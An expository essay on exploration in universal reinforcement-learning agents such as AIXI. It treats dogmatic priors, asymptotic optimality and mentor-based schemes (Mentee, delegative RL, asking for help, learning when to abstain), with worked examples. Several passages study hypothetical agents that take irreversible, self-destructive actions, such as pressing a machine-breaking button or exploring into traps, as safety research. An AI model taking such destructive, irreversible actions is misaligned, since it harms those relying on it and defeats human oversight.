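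The fixed horizon matters here. With the weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, a failed try loses the agent a smaller share of its future reward as it ages, because one step makes up less of its future. The probability of a payoff still shrinks after every failure, but the agent can wait until the potential loss is small enough to justify another try. In this example, that happens once the agent is roughly twice as old as it was at its last failure, so it never gives up for good. Waiting alone can't restore the guarantee for all computable worlds, though. Lattimore and Hutter proved that under this weighting, no deterministic agent is even weakly optimal for all deterministic computable environments. Their proof depends on worlds in which a lower-reward action becomes the better one only after the agent has taken it many times in a row.

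### Orseau's result

Hutter conjectured in 2004 that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. Lattimore and Hutter report that he proved no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior (one that only Bayes' rule changes after the start) is weakly optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments. His key idea was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents choose between exploring and exploiting in a principled way.

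A short argument shows that Bayes-optimal agents fail the strong standard. Such an agent has no need to randomise, since some single action always does at least as well as any lottery over actions. Suppose a deterministic one is in the world where the speculative action never pays. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value before each try is at least 0.05 below the optimum, so a strongly optimal agent can try the action only finitely many times. Let the last try be at step $T$. In the world where the action pays from step $T+1$ onwards, the agent gets the same observations and rewards, so it behaves in the same way and misses half of the attainable value forever. Lattimore and Hutter's version requires a stretch of unpaid actions before the reward arrives, which makes the argument work for any computable discounting.

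One can read this result as a defect in AIXI or in the standard. In *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau at least partly took the second view, calling AIXI's behaviour suboptimal in a certain sense but "still the most rational one". Cohen and colleagues, who knew what continued exploration leads to, also thought it reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that exploring further isn't worth the risk.

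### A prior that prevents learning

But whether exploring is "not worth the risk" depends on the prior, and a universal prior can be very bad. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to build one, called the *dogmatic prior*, that keeps AIXI following almost any chosen policy.

Take an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Define a new environment $\nu$ that produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. At the agent's first departure from $\pi$, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. Then mix the two:

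$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The weights needn't add up to 1, because only their ratio affects what the agent does. Since $\xi$ is part of the mixture, every environment with some weight in $\xi$ also has some in $\xi'$, so $\xi'$ is universal. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of $\nu$.

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of the mixture give the same probability to everything it could observe, so no observation can shift these odds. Departing from $\pi$ is worth nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 otherwise, which comes to at most

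$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon .$$

Under the original mixture, following $\pi$ has value $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})$. Whenever this value is above $\varepsilon$, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one. The agent therefore deviates from $\pi$ only if it expects almost no reward from following it.

In the two-armed bandit, let $\pi$ be the policy of always taking action 0, the worse lever. The agent comes to expect about 1/3 from this lever and values the other at no more than 0.0099, so it never pulls the other. A single reward from the better lever would refute $\nu$, but the agent has no reason to look for one. Even a lever that gave a reward once in 50 pulls could keep the agent from trying the better one. Leike and Hutter give a similar case where the agent must predict a sequence of bits. With a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets one bit in three right,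 AIXI does worse than random guessing.

Such an agent may have no false beliefs about anything it encounters. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1 while it follows that policy. In the bandit, the agent learns how often action 0 gives a reward but remains wrong about action 1.

A dogmatic prior can also make the agent reckless. Let $\pi$ be the policy of repeatedly working the machine for eight steps, lifting the cover and pressing the button. This earns a fair amount of reward while the machine lasts, so an agent with the matching prior keeps to it because it expects a bad outcome if it ever skips a press. Eventually a press breaks the machine, even though the agent has been Bayes-optimal throughout and was not exploring.

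Leike and Hutter show that if the agent cares only about its first $m$ steps, for some finite $m$, every policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior. They also construct a universal prior under which all policies are equally good. In this prior, each program begins with $m$ bits that scramble the agent's actions, and every scrambling is equally likely, so it makes no difference what the agent does.

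### Whether a good prior is easy to find

The definition of AIXI does not rule out a dogmatic prior, even if no designer would choose one on purpose. The prior depends on the length of the shortest program for each world, which depends on the programming language, and the definition leaves the language open. This freedom is fairly harmless for an agent that only predicts a computable sequence and never acts, because a different language changes the bound on its errors only by a constant. No such result holds for AIXI. Leike and Hutter consider the languages behind their bad priors unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory test for a natural one. A test that requires a short translation into a reference language still leaves the reference language to be chosen. The dogmatic language would also do rather well on half of that test, since by their estimate an ordinary program needs only seven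 extra bits to run in it when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

Another possible cure is a training phase that forces the agent to take actions it would not choose. In a forum discussion titled *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, one participant granted that this would take "ridiculously long" if the prior were ridiculous enough, and so accepted that some universal priors are better than others. Training easily cures the dogmatic prior above, because a single departure from $\pi$ that still earns reward refutes $\nu$. But if $\nu$ is changed so that departures bring disaster only after the first million steps, a training phase of a million steps leaves the agent as dogmatic as before.

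A designer also cannot avoid priors by falling back on a weaker standard such as *Pareto optimality*. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy does if the class of environments includes all computable ones. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that rewards the policy forever and punishes the rival from the first time their actions differ.

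The Bayesian agent does better in narrower classes of environments. Leike and Hutter mention that for ergodic Markov decision processes, a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit. A world in which one wrong action leads to permanently low reward is not ergodic, so a dogmatic prior can't deter the agent from exploring by making such a world seem likely. Exploration is also worthwhile because, over a long enough future, its benefits outweigh any finite loss. But ergodicity rules out self-destruction too, so the result doesn't help with the original question.

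### Remedies that bring the exploration back

Recent work on universal agents treats AIXI's tendency to stop exploring in different ways. *From AGI to ASI* presents it as part of how a sensible agent behaves. Unlike agents that get a bonus for novelty, AIXI explores when it expects the result to be useful, and it "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough about its environment. This description fits the agent in Cohen and colleagues' example, but it is less reassuring for the agent stuck on the worse lever, which was 99 per cent certain before it had seen anything.

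*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. It proves that when several such agents interact, and each one's prior gives some weight to the truth, they approach an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. Like Bayes-optimality, this guarantee is relative to what the agent believes.

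*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) tries to recover something closer to the old guarantee for Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant that predicts the value of each of its actions and picks the one with the highest prediction. The original attempt to prove that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal relied on unjustified assumptions. The paper proposes adding *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes a random action on a small fixed share of its steps. The agent's value then ends up within a fixed margin of the optimum, and the size of the margin depends on how often the agent explores.

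But a designer worried about the button would want to avoid random actions. Suppose an agent explores on 1 per cent of its steps, picking one of the two available actions at random, and otherwise always chooses to work. It lifts the cover by accident on one step in 200, and presses the button on one in 200 of those occasions. The machine will last about 800,000 steps on average, and it will eventually break with probability 1. This result doesn't require a No Heaven assumption. The margin in the agent's guarantee allows it to be suboptimal but doesn't stop it from exploring.

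Leike and Hutter had a similar worry about an earlier fix, an agent called BayesExp that adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent. BayesExp is weakly optimal whatever its prior, but only because it takes actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They ended their paper by asking what would be a good standard for such agents. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) keeps the agent Bayesian and has mentors do the exploring, less and less often over time.

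### Why not just be Bayes-optimal?

Cohen and his co-author had called AIXI's decision to stop exploring reasonable. A reader commenting on Cohen's forum post about the paper asked him why they had then concluded that the field needs a theory of how to "parent" artificial agents, rather than that designers should replace asymptotic optimality with Bayes-optimality.

Cohen did not defend asymptotic optimality. He replied that the simplest version of the parenting idea already includes a Bayes-optimal agent, and that the parent is there to help it. Little can be said in general about how far a Bayesian agent will explore or how much it will learn, because both depend on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. He agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one does. But he thought this balance might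 still not be the right one, and he saw no reason to do without a parent if one could steer the agent towards situations where learning and safety conflict less.

Another reader asked for a guarantee that is weaker than asymptotic optimality but still useful in proofs, and that doesn't amount to maximising expected reward. Cohen doubted there was a good answer and pointed only to a theorem in his own paper. The reader later reported that the Bayesian standard was hard to escape, because asking an agent to do well across a range of worlds, with some counting more than others, again means maximising an expectation, and somebody has to choose the weights.

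## The view that someone else should do the exploring

Children explore a lot, but mostly in places that adults have made fairly safe. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents can accept a broken arm but not a broken neck. By the time children are on their own, they are supposed to know enough to tell which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may need something similar, and they propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploring to a mentor.

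The mentor can be a person or an existing system. It doesn't have to be good at the task, which is why Cohen and colleagues avoid the word "expert". But the designer must trust it not to cause the disaster they most want to avoid, so they would want a pilot as mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

### How Mentee decides when to defer

At every step, either the mentor or Mentee chooses the action. Mentee starts with two priors. One covers all computable environments, and Mentee updates it after every step. The other covers the policies the mentor might be following, and Mentee updates it only after steps on which the mentor chose the action. The mentor's real policy must be among the candidates. Both priors must also have finite *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the agent is at the start. An agent that considers eight possibilities equally likely has an entropy of three bits,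 because three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right one.

Mentee defers when it expects to learn something from the mentor, and it measures learning by how far its beliefs move. Let $w(\nu,\pi \mid h)$ be the weight it gives to environment $\nu$ and mentor policy $\pi$ after history $h$. If a further stretch of experience $h'$ follows, the *information gain* is

$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_{\nu,\pi} w(\nu,\pi \mid hh')\,\log\frac{w(\nu,\pi \mid hh')}{w(\nu,\pi \mid h)} .$$

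The information gain is zero if the beliefs stay the same and grows as they change. Mentee can't know $h'$ in advance, so it averages over what it thinks the mentor might do and how the world might respond. The result, $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_m(h)$, is the information it expects to gain if the mentor chooses the next $m$ actions.

Suppose Mentee operates the machine with the covered button and knows how the machine works, but not how its mentor, an engineer, behaves. It gives probability 1/2 to the engineer always working and 1/2 to the engineer lifting the cover half the time. Watching one step then provides 0.31 bits of information on average. If the engineer works for ten steps without lifting the cover, the odds become 1,024 to 1 that the engineer always works, and watching another step provides only about 0.005 bits on average.

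Mentee converts these expected gains into a probability of deferring:

$$\beta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_m(h_{<t-k})\Big\} .$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee defers. The weights for stretches of length 1 add up to at most 1/2, those for length 2 to at most 1/6, those for length 3 to at most 1/12, and so on. These bounds sum to 1, so $\beta$ is never above 1. The formula includes every length because Mentee may learn some things only if the mentor stays in charge for many steps, as on the 20-step walk to a distant button. The sum over $k$ covers recent steps, so a 20-step stretch that looked informative five steps ago still raises the probability of deferring now, and the mentor always has some chance of completing the stretch.

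When Mentee doesn't defer, it acts as AIXI would, taking the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. The formula for $\beta$ is almost the same as the one for the strongly optimal agent Inq. But Inq explores by taking the actions it expects to learn the most from, which can include pressing the button.

### What Cohen and colleagues prove

Their first theorem is that the probability of deferring goes to 0 with probability 1. The second is that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor. If $\pi^M$ is Mentee's policy and $\pi^h$ the mentor's, then

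$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\; V^{\pi^M}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Either result would be easy to get alone. An agent that always defers matches its mentor, and one that never defers needs no help.

The first theorem holds because Mentee can't learn more than there is to know. In the example with the engineer, Mentee starts with one bit of uncertainty about its mentor, so it can gain at most one bit on average from all the steps it ever watches. In general, the expected total gain over non-overlapping stretches is at most the entropy of the prior. Now suppose the probability of deferring kept returning to some fixed level, say 1 per cent. Then for some length $m$, the expected gain would also keep returning to some fixed level. Each time, the mentor would have at least a fixed chance of staying in charge for all $m$ steps, in which case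 Mentee would actually gain that information. Over an endless life the expected total would be infinite, which is impossible if the entropy is finite.

The entropy bounds the average information gain over all the pairs of world and mentor that Mentee considers possible, but the theorem is about the true pair. If the true pair has prior weight $w$, the bound for that pair is the entropy divided by $w$. For a uniform prior over about a million pairs, the entropy is about 20 bits, so the bound is about 20 million bits. A finite bound is enough to prove a result about Mentee's behavior in the long run, but this one gives a designer little idea of how soon Mentee will stop needing help.

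The theorem also does not imply that the deferrals ever end. If the probability of deferring falls as $1/t$, Mentee still defers infinitely often. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake on each deferral would then eventually make one.

To prove the second theorem, Cohen and colleagues show that once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can predict almost correctly what would happen if the mentor took over for the next $m$ steps. Like Bayesian agents generally, it also learns to predict the results of its own policy. When Mentee acts for itself, it follows the policy it estimates to have the highest value, so that estimate is at least as high as its estimate for the mentor's policy. Because both estimates approach the true values, Mentee's policy can't remain worse than the mentor's by any fixed amount.

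These predictions cover only a fixed number of steps, so the theorems require a bounded effective horizon. A fixed discount factor such as 0.9 meets this condition, but the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ don't, because they make the horizon grow with the agent's age.

### Why Mentee doesn't have to press the button

A strongly optimal agent has to keep pressing because it must also do well in the rival world where the next press leads to heaven, whereas Mentee only has to match its mentor. An engineer who never presses the button earns 1/2 per step in both worlds, so a Mentee that also keeps working matches the engineer in both. Mentee may also miss a useful button because it only has to do as well as its mentor.

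But the guarantee has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality. Both values in the second theorem start from Mentee's own history, including its mistakes. If Mentee breaks the machine, the engineer could earn nothing from that point either, so Mentee has still matched its mentor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) group the reward guarantees of Cohen and his co-authors with others that judge an agent relative to its earlier errors. They consider such standards unsuitable where some errors are permanent, because a robotic vehicle, for example, can't make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards.

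Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee is safe only when it explores. If it generalises badly from what it has seen, it may destroy itself on a step where it is trying to earn reward. They present Mentee as proof that an agent can match its mentor while asking for less and less help, even in general environments, but they don't claim that Mentee is safe overall.

This could happen with the machine. If the engineer never lifts the cover, Mentee never sees what the button does, so its beliefs about the button stay close to its prior. In the earlier calculation, pressing was the better choice if the next press had more than about a 22 per cent chance of leading to heaven, so a Mentee whose prior makes heaven that likely will press as soon as it acts for itself. Mentee keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns that the engineer avoids the button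 without treating this as evidence that the button is dangerous.

Alternatively, the agent could act and the mentor could veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better than Mentee if the mentor can recognise the danger in time, but they doubt that it always can. In a complex environment, a disastrous sequence of actions may be so long and unfamiliar that the mentor would never carry it out and might not recognise it when the agent begins. Mentee would avoid such a sequence while exploring, because it defers to the mentor then, but nothing would stop it from carrying out the sequence while pursuing reward.

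### The gridworld experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid, using the software that Aslanides wrote for his thesis. Some cells, all at least five moves from the start, contain dispensers that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell has a 0.2 chance of containing a trap, which gives a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knows where the traps are and avoids them, but otherwise moves at random.

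Cohen and colleagues compared Mentee with this mentor and with three agents that are asymptotically optimal in theory: Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected the most reward. The three agents without a mentor explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 ± 2.5 percent of its steps. It lost some reward because its rate of deferral fell only gradually, and because its planning method made it slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away. The published results come from a single random seed, though they report that several others gave similar results.

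The experiment shows that at least an approximation of the deferral rule can work in practice, and that an agent can do much better than a mentor whose only skill is avoiding traps. It doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the rule. Mentee was the only learner with access to someone who knew where the traps were, and the experiment didn't compare it with an agent that consulted the same mentor on a simpler schedule, such as every fifteenth step.

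The test was also easier for Mentee than the real world might be. Mentee considered only policies in which the mentor, in each cell, picks at random from one or more of the four directions, and the mentor's actual policy was among them. That gives 15 possibilities per cell and $15^{100}$ for the whole grid, but Mentee could learn about each cell separately. It also started with the correct assumption that every cell was empty or contained a wall, a dispenser or a trap.

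The danger that Cohen and colleagues warn about hardly arises in this grid. Mentee's prior gives each of the four contents a probability of 1/4, so the expected reward on entering an unvisited cell is

$$\tfrac14 \times (-30) + \tfrac14 \times 0.75 \approx -7.3 ,$$

and a trap goes on costing 30 at every later step. An agent that maximises expected reward under this prior has every reason to stay in cells it already knows. Its prior and the size of the penalty therefore protect it when it acts for itself. A harder test would include a trap that the agent's prior made look attractive.

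### An agent that treats the mentor's choices as evidence

Kosoy (2019) had already analysed a way for a learner to use what its mentor avoids. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* starts from a problem much like the one behind the theorem on trying everything. In sufficiently general classes of environments, algorithms designed to lose little reward relative to their current position eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not when the agent is controlling a spaceship or performing surgery.

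Kosoy's agent can take an action itself or delegate the choice to an advisor. Kosoy calls the advisor *sane* if, in every state, it never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run and it has more than some fixed chance $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. In a two-armed bandit, where no pull does lasting damage, an advisor that picks a lever at random is sane for any $\epsilon$ below 1/2. An agent that always delegated to it would never do better than average, so the agent must learn to act for itself.

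The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each combining a possible world with an advisor that is sane in that world. It works in intervals. At the start of each interval, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and then follows a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before every action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers possible implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If so, the agent delegates to the advisor. Otherwise, it takes the action itself. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

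Cohen and colleagues describe this agent as taking an action only if it has seen the advisor take it in the same state. The actual rule is a little looser, because the agent may also take an action it hasn't seen the advisor take there if all its remaining hypotheses agree that the advisor might take it. The rule keeps the agent out of traps as long as it hasn't ruled out the true hypothesis, since a sane advisor never takes a ruinous action.

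On the machine, this agent can learn about the button from an engineer who leaves it alone. If the next press led to heaven, a sane engineer would lift the cover on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the occasions when it was closed. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the chance that she would then work through 44 delegations without lifting the cover is below 1 per cent. So if the engineer keeps leaving the cover closed, the agent can become confident that there is no heaven under it without ever looking. Someone who knows no more about the button than the agent does isn't a sane advisor in this sense.

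This assumption about the advisor lets Kosoy prove a stronger guarantee than Mentee's. Kosoy measures regret from the first step and against the best possible policy, so ruining the machine counts as regret no matter when it happens. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor and scale regret to lie between 0 and 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound on regret shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows roughly in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. An agent with a horizon 10,000 times longer therefore has a regret bound ten times smaller and may need only about ten times as many delegations.

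The limit on delegation comes from the same reasoning as for Mentee. Every delegation provides at least a certain amount of information, and the agent can't gain more than it lacked at the start. But when the agent discards unlikely hypotheses, it might discard the true one. Kosoy shows that the chance of this is at most $\eta(N-1)$ for $N$ hypotheses and a threshold of $\eta$. With ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001, it is at most 0.9 per cent.

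Kosoy's proof covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions. The designer also has to list the possible worlds beforehand, and the bounds get worse as the list grows. Cohen and colleagues couldn't use the method for general environments, where no history occurs twice, so the agent can't build a record of what the mentor does in each state.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

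A person who has seen one busy junction knows something about the next. Plaut and colleagues use this kind of similarity to deal with an endless supply of new states. Their agent describes each situation as a point in $n$-dimensional space. They assume that taking the mentor's action from one point at a nearby point has nearly the same consequences as taking the action the mentor would choose there. They call this *local generalisation*. A constant $L$ limits how quickly the consequences can diverge as the distance between the points increases.

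Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on how situations are described. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot 3 millimetres wide and one 3.1 millimetres wide usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a description based on width alone would break the assumption, and a better one would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent must be able to tell exactly how far a new situation is from those in which it has asked before, but it doesn't need to construct the description.

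The algorithm has the agent guess what the mentor would do. Before acting on the guess, the agent looks for an earlier situation, within a set distance of the current one, in which it asked for help and the mentor took the same action. If it finds one, it acts. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. It also asks at random from time to time in familiar situations to improve its guesses. On the machine, the agent never presses the button until the engineer has pressed it in a similar situation.

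The agent still makes mistakes, because its guess can be wrong even where it finds a nearby example. Plaut and colleagues choose the set distance and the rate of random questions so that, as runs get longer, the danger of each mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises. In one dimension, leaving out constants and logarithms, an agent running for 10,000 steps makes about 10 mistakes. Each adds about 1/100 to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of 1/10. Over 100 million steps it makes about 100 mistakes, but each adds only 1/10,000, so the total falls to 1/100.

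They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. An agent that ruins itself while its mentor prospers therefore has very high regret. Over $T$ steps, both this regret and the number of questions grow roughly in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}} ,$$

apart from constants, logarithms and terms that depend on the environment. The exponent is below 1, so the average loss and the share of steps on which the agent asks both go to 0. This requires a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The limit is stricter if the states can arrive in any order at all than if some randomness spreads them out.

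In one dimension, the exponent is 3/4, so the formula gives about 32,000 questions after a million steps, or 3 per cent of steps. In ten dimensions, the exponent is 21/22 and the figure rises to 53 per cent. Getting it down to 3 per cent would take about $10^{33}$ steps. Realistic descriptions of the world have far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that a set of examples collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

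Plaut and colleagues' agent, like Mentee, can avoid trying everything because it is judged against its mentor. Mentee learns from rewards and may outperform its mentor, while Plaut and colleagues' agent ignores rewards and learns only from what the mentor does. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible policy because its advisor sometimes shows it the right action. Plaut and colleagues don't need the mentor ever to be optimal, but they guarantee only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. Their agent must also observe the complete state of the world, which Mentee doesn't have to do.

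Plaut and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They were also interested in cautious learning without a mentor, because a mentor may not always be available.

### Learning when to do nothing

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent that has no one to ask for help. They argue that as AI systems become more common, it may be impractical to give each one a human supervisor, and that even when help is coming, the agent may have to behave safely until it arrives.

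In every round, their agent sees an input and either abstains, which always gives a reward of 0, or *commits* by applying a policy it already has. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but there is no limit on the possible loss. Inputs are again points in a space with $n$ dimensions, and the origin represents a familiar input, where committing is known to be worthwhile. The reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so the agent has some idea of how much it could lose at any point. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about the reward it would have received for committing.

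An agent that always commits in the first round, as many bandit algorithms would, can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough. But caution can fail too. Suppose every input in a run of $T$ rounds is at distance $T$ from the origin, and committing gives either 1 every time or $1 - LT$ every time. The agent can find out which only by committing once, and if the reward is $1 - LT$, that single loss is about as large as the most it could have earned in the whole run. If it never commits, it may miss a reward of 1 in every round. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$ in this case.

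Their own algorithm always abstains outside a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin. It divides the inside into small cubes and commits in each cube until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful. For a million rounds the radius is about 14, so with $L = 1$ the expected loss from a single commitment is about 14 at worst, which is small when spread over all the rounds.

If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the bound on the expected regret has two parts. The part for abstaining outside the ball is $T$ times the probability that an input lies at least $\ln T$ from the origin. The part for learning inside the ball is of the order of

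$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}\,(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(L+\sigma^2) ,$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. Both parts grow more slowly than $T$, but the logarithms make the learning part large for a long time. In one dimension, with $L+\sigma^2$ and the hidden constant set to 1, it doesn't fall below $T$ until the run is longer than about 20 million rounds. An agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most $T$ anyway.

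This agent can refuse some experiments forever and still meet its standard, because the inputs it refuses make up a shrinking share of the total as the planned run gets longer. But it would accept any of those inputs if the planned run were long enough. An input at distance 20 lies outside the ball for a run of a million rounds but inside it for a run of 500 million, so an agent planning for the longer run would be willing to commit there.

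Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that this makes every error in their model recoverable if the run is long enough. The agent always proceeds to the next round, and a long enough future makes any loss small by comparison. If a machine breaks, however, the agent loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards, and a longer future only makes that loss larger. They suggest studying such errors in worlds with inescapable traps.

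## Which possible worlds the agent has to allow for

The proof that the agent must keep pressing the button relies on an alternative world in which the next press leads to heaven. The agent has to allow for this world because the guarantee covers every computable world. A designer could require the same guarantee over a smaller class of worlds, and the actions the agent must try would then depend on which worlds remain in that class.

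### Classes in which the action is never the best choice

Suppose the first press of the button breaks the machine in every world of the class, and the worlds differ only in how much reward each kind of work gives. The agent has to try each kind of work, but it can be strongly optimal without ever touching the button's cover, because it wouldn't gain anything from pressing the button in any of these worlds.

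A discounting agent may choose an action that is fatal in every possible world if it gets enough reward first. Suppose overloading the machine earns a reward of 1 for seven steps and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth $1-0.9^7$, or about 0.52, while ordinary work is worth 0.5, so an agent that knew all this would overload the machine. Leike makes the general point that where recovery is impossible, even the optimal policy can have regret that grows in proportion to time, because discounting makes it short-sighted.

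Nor does the action have to be fatal everywhere. Suppose each press breaks the machine with probability 0.05 and leads to heaven with probability $p$. Pressing is better than working only if

$$0.9\,\big[\,p + (0.95-p)\times 0.45\,\big] > 0.5 ,$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 23 per cent. If $p$ is at most 20 per cent in every world of the class, the agent can leave the button alone and keep its guarantee, even in a world where one press in five leads to heaven. The proof therefore needs a world in which pressing is the best thing to do, and a world in which it sometimes pays off won't do.

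Some existing algorithms narrow the class in this way. Plaut and colleagues describe work in which the agent knows from the start exactly which actions cause a catastrophe, and other work in which it knows one completely safe policy and returns to a starting state from time to time. Such an agent doesn't have to discover the danger itself, but someone has to give it this knowledge.

### When one try is enough

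*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) studies an agent that has to allow for only finitely many worlds, all of them deterministic. Among the worlds that fit its history, the agent picks the one where it could achieve the highest value and follows the best policy for that world. If an observation contradicts the chosen world, the agent drops every world that no longer fits and picks again.

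The agent can drop each world only once, so it eventually stops dropping them. From then on it acts optimally, even if the world it has settled on is not the true one. Its rewards are exactly what it expects, and no policy could earn more in any remaining world, including the true one, which is never dropped. The number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of optimal is also limited. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a gap of more than 0.01, the bound is about 46 steps for each world in the class.

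If the button always does the same thing, the agent needs to press it only once, not infinitely often, to learn what it does. Suppose the class contains two worlds, one where the first press leads to heaven and one where it breaks the machine. The optimistic agent presses at once, which breaks the machine in the second world. A less optimistic agent with the guarantee may wait longer, but it must also eventually press with probability 1, even though the press could break the machine. This is because the two worlds look the same until it presses, and in the first world an agent that never presses misses 0.4 of the attainable value forever.

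A Bayes-optimal agent would press only if it gave the first world a probability above 5/9. Sunehag and Hutter mention that Bayesian agents can fail to become optimal even when they consider a finite class of deterministic worlds and give each one some probability.

Both the fixed rules and the finite class matter. Suppose the class contains 100 deterministic worlds, and the button leads to heaven on the first press in one, on the second press in another, and so on. The agent may then need up to 100 presses. The class of all deterministic computable worlds includes such a world for every number of presses, so no number of harmless presses can rule out heaven on a later one. Lattimore and Hutter built a weakly optimal agent for that class, and it keeps exploring in long bursts forever.

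### When results are random

With random rewards, even fixed rules don't put an end to the trying. The classic result is about bandits. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, considered rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of pulls $n$, whatever the true averages of the arms. They proved that any such rule must pull an inferior arm, on average, at least about $\ln n / I$ times as $n$ grows. If the inferior arm pays with probability $\theta$ and the best arm with probability $\theta^*$, then

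$$I = \theta \ln\frac{\theta}{\theta^*} + (1-\theta)\ln\frac{1-\theta}{1-\theta^*} .$$

This number measures how much evidence each pull provides that the arm is worse than the best one. For arms that give a reward with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, $I$ is about 0.23. The formula then gives about 60 pulls of the worse arm in the first million and about 90 in the first billion, and the count of such pulls grows without limit.

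The proof compares the true bandit with an alternative in which the inferior arm is slightly better than the best one. A rule that pulled that arm too rarely in the true bandit would also pull it too rarely in the alternative, where it should be pulled nearly all the time. Lai and Robbins therefore have to assume that the class always contains an arm slightly better than the best one.

They thought clinical trials were a worthier setting for the problem than slot machines. In a trial, the bound means that even a very good rule gives an inferior treatment to more and more patients. That treatment may permanently harm a patient, but the trial continues with the next patient, and no choice of treatment in the model ends the experiment.

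A strongly optimal agent can take much longer to learn than these rules do, but it can't stop exploring either. Suppose the class contains two bandits. In the first, action 1 gives a reward with probability 2/3 and action 0 with probability 1/3. In the second, action 0 gives a reward with probability 0.9 and is the better action. Suppose also that the agent tries action 0 thirty times, gets ten rewards and never tries it again. This record is about 1.5 trillion times less likely in the second bandit than in the first, but it is possible in both. In the second bandit, the agent would therefore have a tiny chance of giving up the better action forever. The guarantee doesn't allow even this tiny chance, because it has to hold with probability 1.

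An agent that knows enough about the rewards in advance may not need to keep pulling every arm forever. According to *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013), an agent that knows the best arm's average reward, and a lower limit on how far the other arms fall short of it, can keep its total regret below a fixed bound, so it pulls the inferior arms only finitely often. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) gives an algorithm that needs only the best average. Once the agent has established that an arm's average is that high, it has no reason to look for a better one. Knowing only how far the other arms fall short doesn't help in the same way, because an untested arm might be better by that amount instead of worse.

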